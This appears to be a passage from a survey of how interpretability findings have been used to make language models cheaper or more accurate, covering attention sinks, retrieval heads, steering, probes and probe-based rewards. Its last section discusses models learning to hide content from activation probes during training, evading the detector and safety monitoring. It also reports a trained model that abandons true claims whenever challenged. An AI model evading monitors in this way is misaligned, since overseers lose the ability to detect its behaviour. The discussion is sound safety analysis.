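The method lets a chatbot run indefinitely with a short memory, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to understand a long document. The evidence that the finding caused this gain is unusually good. The two runs with perplexities of 5,158 and 5.40 differ only in which four tokens the cache holds. The finding also came before the method. The researchers saw the window fail, looked at the attention maps, formed a hypothesis and built the method from it. They report that NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, two widely used software packages, have adopted the method.

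The counterfactual effect is smaller, because the field would probably have had much the same method within months without the attention maps. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that Han and colleagues arrived at a similar pattern of initial plus recent tokens at the same time, through a theoretical study of why models fail on texts longer than those they trained on.

### Heads that need the whole text

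A cheaper cache for long documents requires some way to keep the middle. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that few heads actually use it. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that it could answer only by copying from that sentence. As the model wrote its answer, they checked each head at every token. A head scored a hit if the token it attended to most lay inside the needle and was the same token that the model was about to write. Its retrieval score is

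score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h the set that head h copied. A head that copied 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9.

The team averaged this score over about 600 tests per model. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Switching off the 50 strongest heads, about 5% of the total, reduced success on the needle test to below 50% in every model, while switching off 50 random heads did far less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluent sentences but made up the facts. This also explains StreamingLLM's losses, because its cache no longer holds the text these heads search.

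Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a caching method in *RazorAttention*. They used a different test to identify heads, feeding the model 2,500 random tokens repeated four times so that meaning could not help. They looked for induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and "echo heads", which attend to the earlier copy itself. The top 14% of heads by induction score and the top 1% by echo score keep a full cache. Every other head keeps four sink tokens and a recent window of 4,000 tokens or a fifth of the input, whichever is larger. For these heads, the method also averages all the discarded keys and values into one "compensation token". On a long input, the cache shrinks to just under a third of its original size (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32).

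Accuracy barely changed. The table gives average scores on LongBench, a set of long-input tasks. H2O, a rival method, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far.

| Model | Full cache | RazorAttention | H2O | StreamingLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 36.03 | 35.87 | 34.16 | 17.00 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 46.15 | 45.97 | 44.29 | 22.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.44 | 34.86 | 32.89 | 9.86 |
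| Baichuan2-13B | 36.41 | 36.45 | 35.69 | 16.27 |

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about cause. On one set of questions, the model scored 46.94% with a full cache and 40.81% when every head kept only the latest 4,000 tokens. Restoring the full cache to the retrieval heads raised the score to 45.48%, recovering about three quarters of the loss, while restoring it to a random set of heads left the score at 40.7%. Choosing heads by what they do clearly worked better than choosing them at random, a comparison that was never made for most of the pruning methods in the previous section.

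Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, kept the division of labour but changed how to find it. They argue that attention scores are a poor guide, because they ignore the value vectors and don't show how much the output changes when a head loses its middle tokens. Instead they gave each key-value head a gate α between 0 and 1 and mixed two kinds of attention:

output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × attention to sinks and recent tokens

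Training adjusted only the gates, not the model's own weights. The aim was for the model to still recall ten 32-word passkeys scattered through a long text, while a penalty on the sum of the gates' absolute values pushed them towards zero. Attention heads whose gates stayed high got a full cache. The search took 2,000 steps, or several hours on eight GPUs.

This closely resembles the gates that Voita and colleagues used to prune attention heads in translation models in 2019, and Xiao and colleagues say that filter pruning in image networks inspired DuoAttention. Interpretability therefore deserves only part of the credit. It gave researchers the idea of checking whether each head needs the middle of the text, but they used an optimizer to find out, and that would have worked just as well without anyone having observed a head copying a needle.

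DuoAttention matched full attention on the needle test with a full cache for 25% of heads in a model without shared keys, and for 50% in a model with grouped-query attention, where heads share keys. In the 80-layer example, keeping all 128,000 tokens for half the key-value heads takes 21 GB. If the other half keep 1,024 tokens each, they need less than 0.2 GB, and the total falls from 42 GB to about 21 GB. In measurements without shared keys, DuoAttention reduced total memory by a factor of up to 2.55 and produced tokens up to 2.18 times faster. With shared keys, it reduced memory by a factor of up to 1.67 and produced tokens up to 1.50 times faster.

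The saving is smaller when heads share keys, because one retrieval head forces its whole group to keep a full cache. If 15% of heads are retrieval heads and they are scattered at random, the chance that a group of eight contains none is 0.85⁸, or 27%, so 73% of groups would have to keep a full cache. Real retrieval heads may cluster more than this, but knowing which heads retrieve still saves less as ordinary engineering lets more heads share keys.

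Rounding is also an alternative to these methods, and can be combined with them. Storing each number in the cache in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut 42 GB to 10.5 GB without any knowledge of attention heads. Xiao and colleagues combined DuoAttention with 4-bit caching and 8-bit weights, and fitted 3.3 million tokens of context for Llama-3-8B onto one GPU, 6.4 times as many as before. The 4-bit cache alone would account for a factor of up to four in that increase.

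More recent work has used retrieval heads to improve accuracy rather than reduce cost. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to prefer their normal answers to those they gave with their retrieval heads switched off. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.28 points on a benchmark with 128,000-token inputs, compared with 0.64 when random heads were switched off instead. For Qwen3-8B at that length, switching off random heads worked slightly better. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads. A model that does this would also have fewer heads whose cache can safely be cut.

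### Building the sink into the model

StreamingLLM works around attention sinks in models that are already trained. Designers who know about sinks can also give each attention head a built-in way to contribute nothing. Su and colleagues find the same order across the literature, with researchers beginning to exploit sinks in 2023, explain them in 2024, and design models to avoid them in 2025.

An early proposal came from Evan Miller, who suggested in 2023 adding 1 to the denominator of softmax:

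p_i = e^(s_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(s_j))

Suppose a head scores 100 tokens at −5 each. The sum in the denominator is about 0.67. With ordinary softmax, the weights still add up to 100%. Miller's version adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights add up to 0.67/1.67, or 40%. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, replace the fixed 1 with e^b, where b is a number each head learns. If a head learns b = 3, the weights in this example add up to only about 3%.

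Here the documents support a causal link. In its model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI compares the term to Miller's softmax and to attention sinks, and explains that it lets a head pay no attention to any token. So the designers knew of the earlier analysis and used it to describe their change. This is better evidence of inspiration than is usually available, but it doesn't show how much the term helps, because the card includes no comparison with a model that lacks it.

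The small experiments that make such comparisons found little effect on ordinary performance. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million weights from scratch: an ordinary model, one with Miller's softmax, and one with a learned sink token at the start of every training text. When streaming, the model with Miller's softmax still relied on several initial tokens, while the model with the sink token needed only that token. The sink-token model's benchmark scores were about the same as the ordinary model's. Sun and colleagues gave each attention head of a small GPT-2 a learned extra key and value. This removed the massive activations, but the model performed no better than a standard one.

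The gpt-oss models also shrink the cache by a method that doesn't depend on head roles. Every second layer attends only to a window of 128 tokens, which roughly halves the cache for long inputs. The designers fixed this pattern before training, and it saves about as much as DuoAttention does on grouped-query models. The sink term may make such windows safer, since the first token soon drops out of them and can't absorb surplus attention.

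Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, instead multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. A gate near 0 makes the head's output close to zero whatever its attention weights are, so the head no longer needs a sink. Their 2025 paper, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants in models with up to 15 billion weights and found that this gate consistently improved performance and made training more stable.

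The weakening of sinks was a result of that comparison, not the researchers' original goal. They attribute the better performance mainly to two other effects of the gate, which adds a nonlinear step to attention and filters the output according to the current token. This seems plausible, given how little the small models gained from losing their sinks. Analysis of sinks thus explained part of Qwen's result afterwards. However, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort had proposed a gate of this kind in 2023 because they had seen that attention heads had difficulty doing nothing. Their paper, subtitled *Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing*, aimed to make models easier to quantize. The idea therefore has an origin in the study of activations, even if Qwen's researchers arrived at their version by comparing designs.

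### Register tokens in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each as a token. Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed that attention maps from several such models contained bright spots on empty background. The tokens there had far larger norms than the others. Probes trained on these tokens recovered little information about their own patches but a good deal about the whole image. The researchers concluded that the models were reusing uninformative patches as scratch space, so they retrained the models with a few blank tokens, called registers, added for that purpose.

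The bright spots disappeared from the patches. Meta's DINOv2 model gained about half a percentage point in classifying ImageNet photographs and considerably more in locating objects without labels, a task that depends on clean attention maps. Some of the other models gained less or not at all. The researchers diagnosed a problem, fixed it, and compared models trained with and without registers, so we can credit the gains to their work fairly confidently.

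The original explanation may still be wrong. Sun and colleagues took DINOv2 models with registers and replaced every register, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This removed any information the registers held about a particular image, yet accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.2 points across four model sizes. In the largest model, the massive activations had all moved into one of the four registers, which received most of the attention in the last layer. Registers seem to work as constants, like sinks in language models, rather than as scratch space. To fix the problem, Darcet and colleagues only needed to notice that the models were misusing certain patches.

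StreamingLLM likewise needed the observation that initial tokens receive a large share of attention, but not the explanation involving massive activations. In both cases, a shallow understanding produced the gain, and the deeper explanation came later. This history offers little evidence that complete reverse engineering would bring large benefits.

### Was this a spillover from safety research?

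In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford researcher Christopher Potts cites work on attention sinks and register tokens as evidence against the claim that interpretability never improves models. He concedes that such studies may be informal and rely partly on intuition, but insists that "it is still interpretability work". He is right on the broad definition, and the evidence is stronger than anything in the pruning literature. The findings came before the methods that use them, StreamingLLM and RazorAttention beat controls that differ only in which tokens or heads they protect, and the design of gpt-oss includes a version of the idea. This is probably the best case that looking inside models has made them more efficient, although grouped-query attention and rounding have each saved more memory.

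These findings are much weaker evidence of spillover from safety research. StreamingLLM came from researchers at MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA who wanted to deploy models on endless text. RazorAttention came from Huawei. Bondarenko and colleagues were working on quantization, and Darcet and colleagues on better image features. Wu and colleagues came closest to a safety aim, as they hoped that knowledge of retrieval heads would help to reduce hallucination. Academic researchers had also seen attention concentrate on a separator token in BERT by 2019, well before the safety community turned to language models.

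Safety-motivated work contributed at one point. Wu and colleagues say two things inspired their search. One was induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022, and the other was CopyNet, an older network designed to copy words from its input, so a search for copying heads could have started without Anthropic's paper. Tang and colleagues also credit the discovery of induction heads with motivating RazorAttention. Safety researchers came close to finding the sink too. In 2023 Heimersheim and Turner reported on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that the first token's vector in GPT-2 grows much faster than the others. Sun and colleagues cite that post as an earlier observation of the phenomenon, but StreamingLLM came from researchers who were trying to make the cache smaller.

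## Can reading or steering activations at run time improve a model's answers?

The methods described so far mostly make a model cheaper to run and are meant to leave its answers unchanged. Researchers can also use a model's activations while it is answering, without changing its weights. They can change the activations to steer the model, or read them with a probe and act on the result, for example by stopping a chain of reasoning that has already reached the right answer. Both methods have raised scores or saved tokens in experiments, but they should be compared with prompting and fine-tuning rather than with the unmodified model.

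### Adding a vector

Steering replaces an activation vector h as follows:

h ← h + αd

Here d is a direction and α sets how far to move along it. To find d, researchers usually write one set of prompts that contains a concept and another that doesn't, run the model on both, and record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) defines the mean-difference vector as the average for the first set minus the average for the second. If the averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8).

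Suppose the model is processing a token with h = (1, 2), and α is 3. Steering adds αd = (1.8, 2.4), so h becomes (2.8, 4.4). The component of h along d rises from 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 to 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 5.2, an increase of exactly α. The part of h at right angles to d does not change.

Too large an α damages the text partly because that unchanged part becomes too small relative to the whole vector. Most models rescale the stream before each layer reads it, so when one component grows, the others shrink. In the example, the part at right angles to d has length 0.4 before rescaling, and it falls from 18% to 8% of the whole vector's length. With α = 30 it would fall to about 1%, and the next layer would receive nearly the same vector at every token, as it does at an attention sink. Later layers would also have to process vectors unlike any in training. And since each word the model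 generates becomes part of its input, one garbled word makes the next more likely to be garbled.

The usable range of the steering strength, α, is small. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an experiment in making a Llama model talk about the Eiffel Tower, found that the best strength was about half the typical size of a layer's activations, but it was hard to find one value that worked across prompts. Ramp Labs, a company research group, found that the right strength also varies by concept. A strength that gently moved a Qwen model towards "expense management" could make it incoherent when the concept was 17th-century Dutch painting. Steering early layers corrupted grammar, while steering late layers disrupted fluency without much effect on what the model was reasoning about.

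### More truthful answers and better translations

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Li and colleagues, was an early attempt to make a model's answers more accurate by steering its activations. The team trained a probe on each attention head, using questions with answers labelled true or false. They picked the heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones, and shifted those outputs in the "true" direction while the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the Alpaca model's score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

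However, Alpaca was a weak model even in 2023, and the directions came from other questions in the same benchmark. Steering harder also made the model less helpful, because a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. Simple steering vectors in general have done poorly in later comparisons. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering methods in their benchmark *AxBench* and found that a plain instruction controlled a model better than any of the vectors.

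The most prominent recent claim that steering improves capability comes from Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which they posted in 2025 and published in *Science* in February 2026. They find d with a Recursive Feature Machine, an algorithm that learns which directions in the activations matter for predicting a concept. It first fits a flexible predictor f to activations from prompts with and without the concept. It then computes the gradient of f at each of the N examples, which is the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, and combines the gradients into a matrix:

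M = (1/N) Σ_i ∇f(h_i) ∇f(h_i)ᵀ

The algorithm uses M to redefine which activations count as similar, fits the predictor f again, and repeats. The steering vector for that layer is the top eigenvector of the final M, which is roughly the direction to which f is most sensitive.

The procedure needs little data or compute. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that finding a concept and steering towards it took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one GPU. An SAE has to learn thousands of features before anyone can look for the right one. In an interview with MIT News, Radhakrishnan compared the SAE approach to fishing with a big net to catch a single species.

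The team steered open models towards 512 concepts, such as fears, moods and places, and found newer and larger models easier to steer. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) later tested a refined method on the same 512 concepts, and it worked for about 95% of them in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures measure control over what a model talks about, not whether it gets more questions right. In the main capability result, steering beat prompting at translating programs from Python to C++, a kind of task the university's account calls "narrow, precise".

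An earlier version of the preprint shows why translation suits the method. The researchers asked a model to restate a Python program and added a vector for JavaScript, and the model wrote JavaScript. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the translations from 1 to 5. The researchers ran 15 of the top-rated programs, and 14 worked without correction. This shows that a vector can replace an instruction, but not that it works better than one. In the same version, a vector that worked as intended also produced a false answer. When the researchers steered Llama towards the physicist Isaac Newton and asked about Cam Newton, an American football player, it described Cam Newton as an English mathematician born in 1646.

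There is some evidence of gains elsewhere. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that steering a single layer improved performance in languages other than English. Steering did about as well as translating the input into English first, and better than optimized prompts, which most such studies don't test against. In *Deep Noir* (2026), steering small models towards the right letter in multiple-choice reasoning questions was less successful. A Llama model with about a billion weights improved the most, by 3.1 points. Other models of that size stayed flat or got slightly worse, and a model with 7 billion weights lost 2 points. The vectors also didn't always carry over to new data. On a classification task, one vector raised accuracy by 30 points on the dataset it was found on and lowered it by 28 points on another.

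### Can steering make a model reason?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they do much better at mathematics than the base models they are trained from. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) examined 100 chains from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o. It found that reasoning models explore several approaches, test examples and revise earlier steps, while ordinary models tend to work through the steps in order. If a base model can already do these things but doesn't do them at the right moments, steering might be enough to bring them out.

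Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this idea in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025, revised 2026). They trained a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 features, on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its chains of thought. Each feature turned out to represent a kind of step, such as checking a result. They then ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and noted where the two models predicted different tokens. They used these places to train one steering vector per kind of step, for use in the base model, and a small network that sets α.

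At run time both models predict each token. If they agree, the system writes that token. If they disagree, the SAE picks a kind of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the base model writes the token with the matching vector added. The share of the gap this closes is

(steered score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

The table gives results for five pairs of models on MATH500, a set of competition problems. The last column gives the share for GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Developers trained the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and the R1-Distill models to imitate reasoning chains written by DeepSeek-R1. QwQ had both kinds of training.

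| Base model and reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Gap closed, MATH500 | Gap closed, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1-Distill-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1.2% | −3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3% | 29.1% |

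Across three benchmarks, steering only 5–12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap for the four reinforcement-learning pairs. The paper reports an average of 11% for distilled models, but that matches its own results only if QwQ is included. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figures for distilled models could also come from a weakness in how they trained the vectors.

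Control experiments suggest that the vectors matter. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on MATH500 and GSM8K. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

This doesn't produce a cheaper reasoning model, though, because the reasoning model has to run alongside the base model at every token. The combination costs more than the reasoning model alone and nearly always scores lower. The reasoning model also determines where to steer and which vector to use, so the experiment can't show that the base model would reason well without it. Fine-tuning avoids this problem. Venhoff and colleagues cite a study in which rank-1 LoRA, a method that trains a very small addition to the weights, recovered 73–90% of reasoning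 performance. The steering result is more useful for suggesting that reasoning training could be much lighter than it is. This work is more closely connected to safety than the work on attention sinks, since it was supported by MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Venhoff and colleagues also hope to inform more efficient ways of getting base models to reason.

Researchers can also learn a steering vector through the same kind of training that produces a reasoning model, while keeping the model's weights fixed. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that such vectors account for a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. Part of this effect comes from the vector in the last layer, which mainly makes the model more likely to begin its answer with a word like "To" or "Step". A prompt could also encourage this. Adding a fixed vector at every token has the same effect as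 changing one of the layer's bias terms, so training such a vector is a very small form of fine-tuning.

*Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) tested whether a vector trained on mathematics also helps with programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, the researchers gave each of four small models eight attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The vector raised scores by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, for example from 30.47% to 33.47% in Qwen3-4B. But the models had been trained with steering and may have come to depend on the vector, so a fairer baseline would be the same model trained without steering.

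### Shorter chains of thought

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they already have, and every extra token costs money. Several teams have looked for a direction in the activations that separates verbose reasoning from concise reasoning. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, cites several of these methods, including one by Azizi and colleagues. They computed the difference in activations between verbose and concise solutions to the same problems, and added this vector to the model's activations as it reasoned. They reported that this shortened reasoning by up to 67% on MATH500 and GSM8K while maintaining accuracy.

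That saving is large, but one can also shorten chains without looking at activations. *Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) stops the model from writing words such as "Wait" that introduce another round of checking. It reported chains up to 27–51% shorter, depending on the model family, without loss of performance. The two papers used different models and tasks, so their figures don't show which method is better. But since banning a few words removes much of the excess, a steering method should get credit only for what it saves beyond that.

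### Stopping when the answer is right

A probe can save tokens more selectively, because it can let the model keep reasoning when its current answer is wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether an intermediate answer in its chain of thought was correct. A chain may contain several such answers because the model rechecks its work and tries again. The software ends the reasoning and returns the first answer whose score reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, the model continues after a first answer that scores 0.4 and stops after a second that scores 0.93.

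The probe's scores were well calibrated, so about 90% of answers with a score near 0.9 were right. An operator can therefore choose roughly how much risk of a wrong answer to accept in exchange for shorter chains of reasoning. Using the scores to decide when to stop reasoning took 24% fewer tokens without reducing performance. The hidden states also contained information about whether an answer would be correct even before the model had finished writing it.

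This is a stronger case than most of the steering results, because the probe reads the activations without changing them, so it can't make the text less fluent. It also adds very little computation. But it needs labelled examples, and it suits tasks in which a model states a short answer that someone can check, rather than tasks like essay writing, which have no intermediate answer to classify.

An alternative to a trained probe is to ask the model whether it has reasoned enough to answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) proposes such a method, but also cites evidence that reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong, and become more so as they reason for longer. If so, a trained probe should be more reliable than the model's stated confidence, though only a direct comparison at equal token savings would show whether it is.

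Elsewhere, reading activations has beaten asking the model by a much smaller margin. The earlier version of Beaglehole and colleagues' preprint compared the two ways of detecting untruthful answers using F1, a score that combines the share of untruthful answers a detector catches with the share of the answers it flags that are actually untruthful. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, asking the model gave an F1 of 0.892, while detectors that combined activations from several layers scored between 0.898 and 0.907.

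### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

AxBench is the most systematic comparison of steering with ordinary methods. Christopher Potts, a defender of interpretability, co-wrote it, so hostility towards the field can't explain its results. Each method has to make a Gemma model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. The concepts come from the feature labels of large SAEs that already existed for the Gemma models.

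A language model then judges each answer, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the original instruction, and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with 2 points for the concept and 1 for each of the others gets

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2

An answer that scores 0 on any criterion gets 0 overall, so a method can't score well by steering so strongly that the model repeats the concept in broken sentences.

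Wu, Arora and colleagues found that prompting steered models best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive, even though the test concepts came from SAE features. Mean-difference vectors, which need only two averages, steered better than SAEs and were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. The researchers also proposed a new method that learns a single direction from labelled examples. It performed much better than the SAEs but didn't beat prompting.

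Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs. A feature's label often describes the texts that activate it, which may differ from the effect of amplifying it. When they used supervision to select and label features, SAEs came close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This correction is fair, but it doesn't change the ranking, because LoRA itself scored below prompting. The need for supervision also weakens the practical case for SAEs, since a team with labelled examples could use them to compute a mean-difference vector or fine-tune the model without training an SAE.

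Prompting also worked better than steering alone in other tests. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* improved on AxBench's SAE results by setting a feature to a fixed value instead of adding to it, but a direct instruction worked better. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, on two Llama models with 10 steering goals and 30 prompts. Simple prompting was about the best method overall. Auto Steer alone lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and produced less of the intended behaviour than prompting, though it worked better when combined with a prompt.

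All these tests measure whether a method can change a model's topic or style, which instructions do well. They are weaker evidence about accuracy, where a user may not know what instruction to give. Telling a model to be correct isn't useful, while a probe can detect a correct answer that the model would otherwise keep rechecking. The results on code translation and multilingual performance suggest that steering can sometimes improve accuracy more than prompting does. But fine-tuning can also teach a model what a prompt can't express, and few of these studies compare a steered model with one fine-tuned on the same examples.

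### Use in deployed models

No major developer is publicly known to use steering to improve the performance of a deployed model. The best-known public release of a steered model was Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic offered briefly in 2024 after amplifying an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model kept bringing the bridge into unrelated conversations, which showed that steering could control its behaviour but made its answers less useful. Companies disclose little about how they run their models, so some may use steering without saying so. But fine-tuning is easier, because a company can do it once and then run the model without choosing a layer and a strength for every behaviour. Outside researchers can't easily find out whether steering would help the strongest commercial models, because they have no access to the activations. The *Science* team could not test its method on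 Claude for that reason.

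## Can internal signals be used to train better models?

Researchers have also used internal signals to train models, rather than to intervene at run time. They have used a probe's output as a reward, trained small edits to activations instead of changing the weights, chosen training examples by the features they activate, and traced a model's faults to bad data. Rewards from probes have produced the largest reported gain and drawn the most serious objection.

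### Rewarding a model with a probe

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. In mathematics and programming, software can often check answers almost for free. But a long biography may contain 60 factual claims, and checking them usually takes another language model with web search, which is slow and expensive.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire took the reward from probes instead. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights, to make fewer false claims. Gemma first answered about 21,000 questions, four times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out nearly 5 million checkable claims, looked them up on the web, and found no support for 23% of them. Gemma then tried to correct or withdraw the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded its attempts.

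The team used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's residual stream at layer 20, and in two cases also at layer 30. One probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction has dealt with the error. Reinforcement learning then repeats five steps:

1. The model in training writes long answers to factual questions.
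2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answers, and the probes use its activations to flag claims that are at least 70% likely to be false.
3. The model in training sees each flagged claim in a separate context, chooses to maintain, correct or retract it, and writes a short passage doing so. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
4. The frozen copy reads each attempt, and the correction or retraction probe turns its activations into a reward.
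5. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

A correction that the probe rates at 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8. A retraction with the same rating gets about 0.52, because correcting a mistake is harder and more useful than withdrawing it. A further adjustment is meant to produce 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Maintaining the claim gets no reward, and unreadable text gets a penalty of 0.2.

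The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of that requires running the probes after training too and inserting the model's corrections into its answers as it writes. The table shows the average number of false claims left per answer, calculated from the paper's detailed results. It excludes claims that the model corrected or retracted, but includes true claims that it wrongly revised.

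| Setup | False claims left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original Gemma with probes and inserted corrections | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained Gemma with probes and inserted corrections | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction | 7.4 | 58% |

Probes that interrupt the original model therefore produce more than half of the gain without any reinforcement learning. Training nearly doubles the gain from the probes alone, but a company that wanted only better weights would get the 10% gain.

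Training also made the model give in almost every time it was challenged. The probes wrongly flag about one true claim per answer. The original Gemma stood by 29–44% of these claims, while the trained model stood by almost none. This is expected, because the reward gave no credit for maintaining a claim.

Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards with probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. The smaller figure covers only the rewards, not the millions of labels that Gemini had already produced and that the probes depend on. A cheaper alternative is to let Gemma grade its own corrections in words. When the software chose among 256 attempts, using the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's own grades.

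Scores on other benchmarks changed little. The largest change was a drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, and scores on GSM8K and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose by a point or less. The mathematics result is weak evidence that training did no harm, because the team measured the original model at 23.3 on a test where Google reports 83.8. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so its improvement did not come from saying less.

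Goodfire made these measurements itself, and it sells interpretability tools to AI developers. Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the grades for the final results, so any systematic mistake in its judgement would affect both. An outside replication with a different grader would be more convincing. It should also include a reward model trained on the same labels but given only the text, to show how much of any benefit comes from the activations rather than the labels.

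### Can a model learn to fool the probe?

The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) applies an old AI safety warning to Goodfire's work. If developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds unwanted content in its activations, the model may learn to encode that content in a form the detector can't recognize. The detector then no longer works, and the unwanted behaviour remains. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way improves the score, and moving some information to another direction in the residual stream may take a smaller adjustment than removing the behaviour. Safety writers call training against a detector in this way "the Most Forbidden Technique".

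Goodfire concedes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay on its research plans, that naive training against a probe fails in this way. Its main safeguard is to run the reward probe on the frozen copy, not on the model in training. The model in training can then affect its reward only through the text it writes, so hiding information in its own activations doesn't increase its reward. It could still find wording that misleads the frozen copy. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues also check that each correction is readable and specific, and penalize the model for drifting too far from its earlier outputs.

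In this experiment the safeguard mostly worked. When the model made a single attempt and nothing was inserted into its answers, the share of correctly flagged errors that Gemini judged fixed rose from about 4% to about 17%, so the model learned to correct errors, not just to avoid being flagged by the probe. The false-claim detector also kept working on the trained model's own activations, catching 61% of false claims compared with 62% before training. With corrections inserted into the answers, however, its catch rate fell from 62% to 56%. This may be because the remaining errors were harder to detect, or because the model was beginning to evade the probe.

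The test was also mild. It ran for 360 training steps on a fairly small model, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimization might break the safeguard. Because the test concerned factual errors, it provides little evidence about deception, where a stronger model might write text that also misleads the frozen copy.

Goodfire's essay proposes two other safeguards, with less evidence. Developers could train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another, for example SAEs that need little compute during training and slower, more thorough methods before release. Goodfire calls this hypothetical and admits that its most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent information. A model that evades one may therefore evade the others.

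The other proposal is to control what a model learns from each example. When a model trains on arithmetic written in pirate slang, it gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses SAE features to split the training update into parts with readable labels, so that a developer could keep the arithmetic and reject the slang. Deleting the pirate direction from the update fails, because the model learns to represent the slang in another way. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this problem, but its essay describes them only in general terms. Goodfire also acknowledges that ordinary methods, such as training on pairs of answers with and without the slang, could solve the pirate example.

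The LessWrong post's author recognizes that this differs from penalizing bad thoughts, but doesn't know whether the difference is enough. A commenter argues that some ways of linking interpretability to rewards would help and others would make matters worse, and that the field needs a theory to tell them apart. Until it has one, a developer who trains on internal signals to improve performance may be making those signals less useful to the safety teams that need them for monitoring.

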